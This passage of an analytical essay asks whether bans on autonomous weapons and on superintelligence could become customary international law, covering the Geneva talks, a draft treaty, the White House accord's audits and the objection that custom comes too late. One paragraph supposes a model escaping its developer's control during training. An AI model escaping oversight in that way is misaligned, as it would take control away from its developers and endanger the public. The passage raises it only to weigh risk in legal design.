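The military-interest explanation predicts this result. The opponents included major arms producers, and Russia defended the weapons as useful rather than complaining that others might cheat. But the visibility explanation also predicts a weak ban here, because outsiders can rarely see whether a weapon is acting autonomously. Better evidence would be how these governments responded to a method that reliably proved whether software had chosen a target. If they still refused a ban, visibility could hardly be their main concern.

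A veto in Geneva doesn't formally prevent a customary rule, because custom doesn't require consensus. The 100 or so governments that want a ban could declare autonomous attacks on people illegal and protest each one. But the states that make and use the weapons would object from the start. They could prevent a general rule, as the nuclear powers did, or at least claim to be persistent objectors.

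Among the opponents, Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to Reuters (2026). That position makes it hard for either to claim that an attack falls outside the laws of war because a program carried it out. The structural explanation predicts this combination of old rules that everyone accepts and new bans that need a treaty. The ICRC (2026) is still pressing for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.

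### Superintelligence and outside audits

Campaigners have also proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The signatories, who include leading AI researchers, signed as individuals, so their signatures, like a company's promises, are not state practice. Restraint by governments would also be little evidence of a customary ban until a government that could build superintelligence was known to have decided not to.

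Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who advocate a ban, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in training, track AI chips and forbid certain research. The draft makes verification central because the parties would not trust one another. Both the visibility and the structural explanations predict that a development ban would need this kind of treaty. It is still only a proposal, and the explanation from military interest predicts that neither leading power would sign while it thought it could gain a lasting advantage by going ahead with development.

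The United States government has chosen a milder approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

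These audits could cover testing and internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise learn about mainly from the developer. But the accord is not a ban, and other governments learn nothing from an auditor who reports only to a company or to the US government. Audits would contribute more to customary law if several governments made them compulsory, published the results and told one another that international law required them.

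No ban or commitment in the table below is customary law, but the general customary rules on conduct in war apply to AI weapons as they do to any others.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Marketing, putting into service and using certain systems | Law in the EU |
| Expert group's report on autonomous weapons | Mainly use and human control | Adopted by consensus, not binding |
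| Review conference decision | Further work on an instrument by 2028 | Political commitment |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development | Private proposal |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training, chips and research | Private proposal |
| White House accord | Safety teams, audits and internal controls | Voluntary commitments |

### The objection that custom comes too late

If custom grows out of breaches and protests, a ban can't become custom without breaches, and with some AI systems those breaches might cause irreversible disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule becomes settled after ten widely condemned breaches and that each one has a 5 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster by the time the rule is settled would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10).

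The objection is even stronger if the danger arises during development, because a ban on use applies only when somebody uses the system. If a model escaped its developer's control during training, no state would have used it against anyone, so protests about uses would not have addressed the risk. Other governments might also not learn of the escape until the harm was done.

Waiting is risky even for ordinary weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that technology could overtake the talks. He was speaking of treaty negotiations, but delay creates an additional problem for custom. As armies rely more on autonomous weapons, more states have a reason to oppose a ban, and there is less restraint to cite as practice.

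A ban doesn't always have to be breached before it becomes customary law. In 1995 the parties to the same Convention banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them in battle, and ten years later the ICRC's study listed the ban on their use as customary. If the study is right, this counts against any version of the visibility explanation that requires breaches. But it offers only modest encouragement to people who want to ban advanced AI, because armies could easily do without blinding lasers. The 1995 protocol also bans only the use and transfer of these weapons and doesn't cover making or keeping them.

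A use ban can also make a later possession ban easier to adopt. The Chemical Weapons Convention built on a ban on use that most governments already accepted, and a stockpile had little lawful purpose once states gave up the right to retaliate with gas. A ban on AI-run attacks against power grids might likewise make a program built only for such attacks harder to justify.

The comparison has serious limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention came 68 years after the Geneva Protocol, and most people who want to prohibit superintelligence do not expect to have that long.

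The argument from lawful purpose also works badly for general AI models. A shell full of sarin is useful only as a weapon, but a model that can attack a power grid can probably also write software and help defend the grid. Banning such attacks would leave most of the reasons for owning the model. The argument therefore works best for specialised systems, such as a drone designed to hunt people. For the models that worry the objectors most, a use ban could at best build habits of cooperation, and governments that took the danger seriously would have to negotiate limits on development directly.

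### What would count against each prediction

Most of these predictions are still untested, because governments have had few chances to react to an AI attack they could clearly trace to a state. The following developments would count against the predictions.

- Visibility would lose support if several AI attacks became public, governments agreed on who was responsible, and hardly any of them called the attacks illegal. A customary ban on training or possessing certain models that formed without inspections, or without any other way to check compliance, would be stronger evidence against it.
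- Military interest would lose support if the United States or Russia accepted a legal ban on autonomous attacks against people while its own generals still rated the weapons highly. It would also be in trouble if states kept refusing to ban an AI use that none of them wanted, such as automatic nuclear launch.
- The structural explanation would lose support if custom came to forbid a peacetime use of AI, such as faking another country's election news, with no treaty behind it. Governments could also undermine it by claiming that the old laws of war do not cover attacks by software.

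The talks due to finish by 2028 may provide some of this evidence, particularly if the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling is restored. Governments might reject it because nobody could check compliance, as the visibility explanation predicts, or because they want to keep the weapons, as the military explanation predicts. The reasons they give would help distinguish the two explanations only if better means of checking compliance were already available.
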